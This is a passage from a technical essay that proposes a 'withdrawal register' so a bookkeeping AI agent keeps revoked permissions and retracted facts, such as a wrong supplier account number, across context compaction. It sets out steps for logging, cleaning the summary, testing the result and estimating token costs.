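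An agent should treat a permission missing from its list as refused only for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Applying this rule to every action would make the agent useless, since nobody lists every file it may open. For delegated permissions, the list must also record who granted what to whom.

### One compaction with a withdrawal register

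The following procedure is the author's synthesis of these methods, and its parts have not been tested together. It covers the bookkeeper's steps from Wednesday's messages to the end of Thursday's compaction.

On Wednesday, as soon as the manager's message arrives, a small model checks it for withdrawals. It finds two, and the software creates a record for each:

| Field | Record W1 | Record W2 |
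|---|---|---|
| Kind | Revocation | Retraction |
| Target | Monday's message allowing reminders without asking | The supplier's account number in Monday's email |
| Issued by | The manager, from a signed-in account | The manager, from a signed-in account |
| Date of the message | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Takes effect | From Wednesday | From the start |
| What applies now | Ask before each reminder | No valid number; ask the manager |
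| Affected entries | The plan to send reminders on Friday | The refund and the closed dispute |
| Evidence | Link to the manager's message | Link to the manager's message |

**Who may issue a withdrawal.** The software identifies the sender by the account that sent the message, never by the text. Only the person who gave a permission, or someone with authority over that person, may revoke it. More people can issue retractions, because it is usually safe to pause using a number. If a supplier emails that its account number was wrong, the agent can stop using that number at once. It should check any new number given in the same email before accepting it, since fraudsters also send such emails.

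To find the entries a withdrawal applies to, a program first looks for exact matches, such as the account number with spaces removed. A model then proposes entries that refer to the number in other words, such as "the usual account". The model may only choose from existing entries, so it cannot rewrite a fact by accident. If the manager's message could refer to two suppliers, the agent pauses the use of both numbers and asks which one was meant. The software then follows the recorded links from the number to the refund and the closed dispute, and marks both as unsupported.

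**Cleaning the summary's input.** On Thursday, before the summarising model reads the history, the software makes a working copy. It replaces the account number with "withdrawn, see W2" and removes the reminder permission and Friday's plan. It changes "the disputed refund arrived" to "a payment arrived, sender unconfirmed". The software must also edit the previous summary in the same way, or the new one may copy the number from it. The original transcript stays unchanged on disk so anyone can check what happened.

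**Adding the register back.** The software places the current records after the new summary, word for word and with their original dates. For the bookkeeper, two lines are enough:

- W1, Wednesday, manager: ask before sending any payment reminder. Monday's permission has ended.
- W2, Wednesday, manager: the supplier's account number in Monday's email is wrong. No correct number yet; ask the manager.

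The first line begins with what the agent should do, because positive instructions worked better than withdrawals alone in Zhu's tests. The second line identifies the number without repeating it. If the agent opens Monday's email again, the software attaches W2 to it. Shen and colleagues' guard similarly checks records when an agent reads them.

**Probing the result.** Before the agent continues, the software tests the new context on a copy of the agent whose tools have no real effect:

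| Test | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Search the summary for the old account number | No match |
| Request this week's reminders "as usual" | The agent asks the manager first |
| Request payment of the supplier's invoice | The agent asks for the account number |
| Ask whether the disputed refund arrived | The agent says that this is unconfirmed |
| Request a list of overdue invoices | The agent provides it |

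The last test checks that the agent hasn't become too cautious. The test should use the model that will do the real work, because models differ in how they act on the same summary. If the agent fails, the software rewrites the summary from the cleaned copy. If the agent fails again, the software stops and alerts the manager.

**Changing and discarding records.** The software never edits a record. The archive that Nakayashiki used also leaves old records unchanged, and a separate entry shows which newer record replaced each one. If the manager writes on Friday that the account number was right after all, the software adds W3, which cancels W2 and restores the number with Friday's date, and then rechecks the refund and the dispute. W1 can leave the agent's context once a gate enforces the list of permissions, but it should stay on disk to explain why reminders stopped. W2 must remain available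 while the agent can still read the email or derive the wrong number again.

With 200 withdrawals of 40 tokens each, the register would take 8,000 tokens. That is 0.8 per cent of a million-token window and about 5 per cent of a history compacted at 150,000 tokens, but 13 times the length of a 600-token summary. Sending the whole register at each of 500 steps would add 4 million input tokens, although caching could reduce the price. Sending only the ten most relevant records would add 200,000. It would also avoid relying on the model to follow 200 entries at once, far more than in Chen's largest test, which placed a rule among 15 others.

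Finding the withdrawals is likely to be harder than storing them. ConPACT's extractor catches 93 per cent of restrictions on average, and 88 per cent of restrictions on actions. If the small model caught withdrawals at the first rate, 14 of the 200 would never reach the register. At the second rate, about 24 would not.
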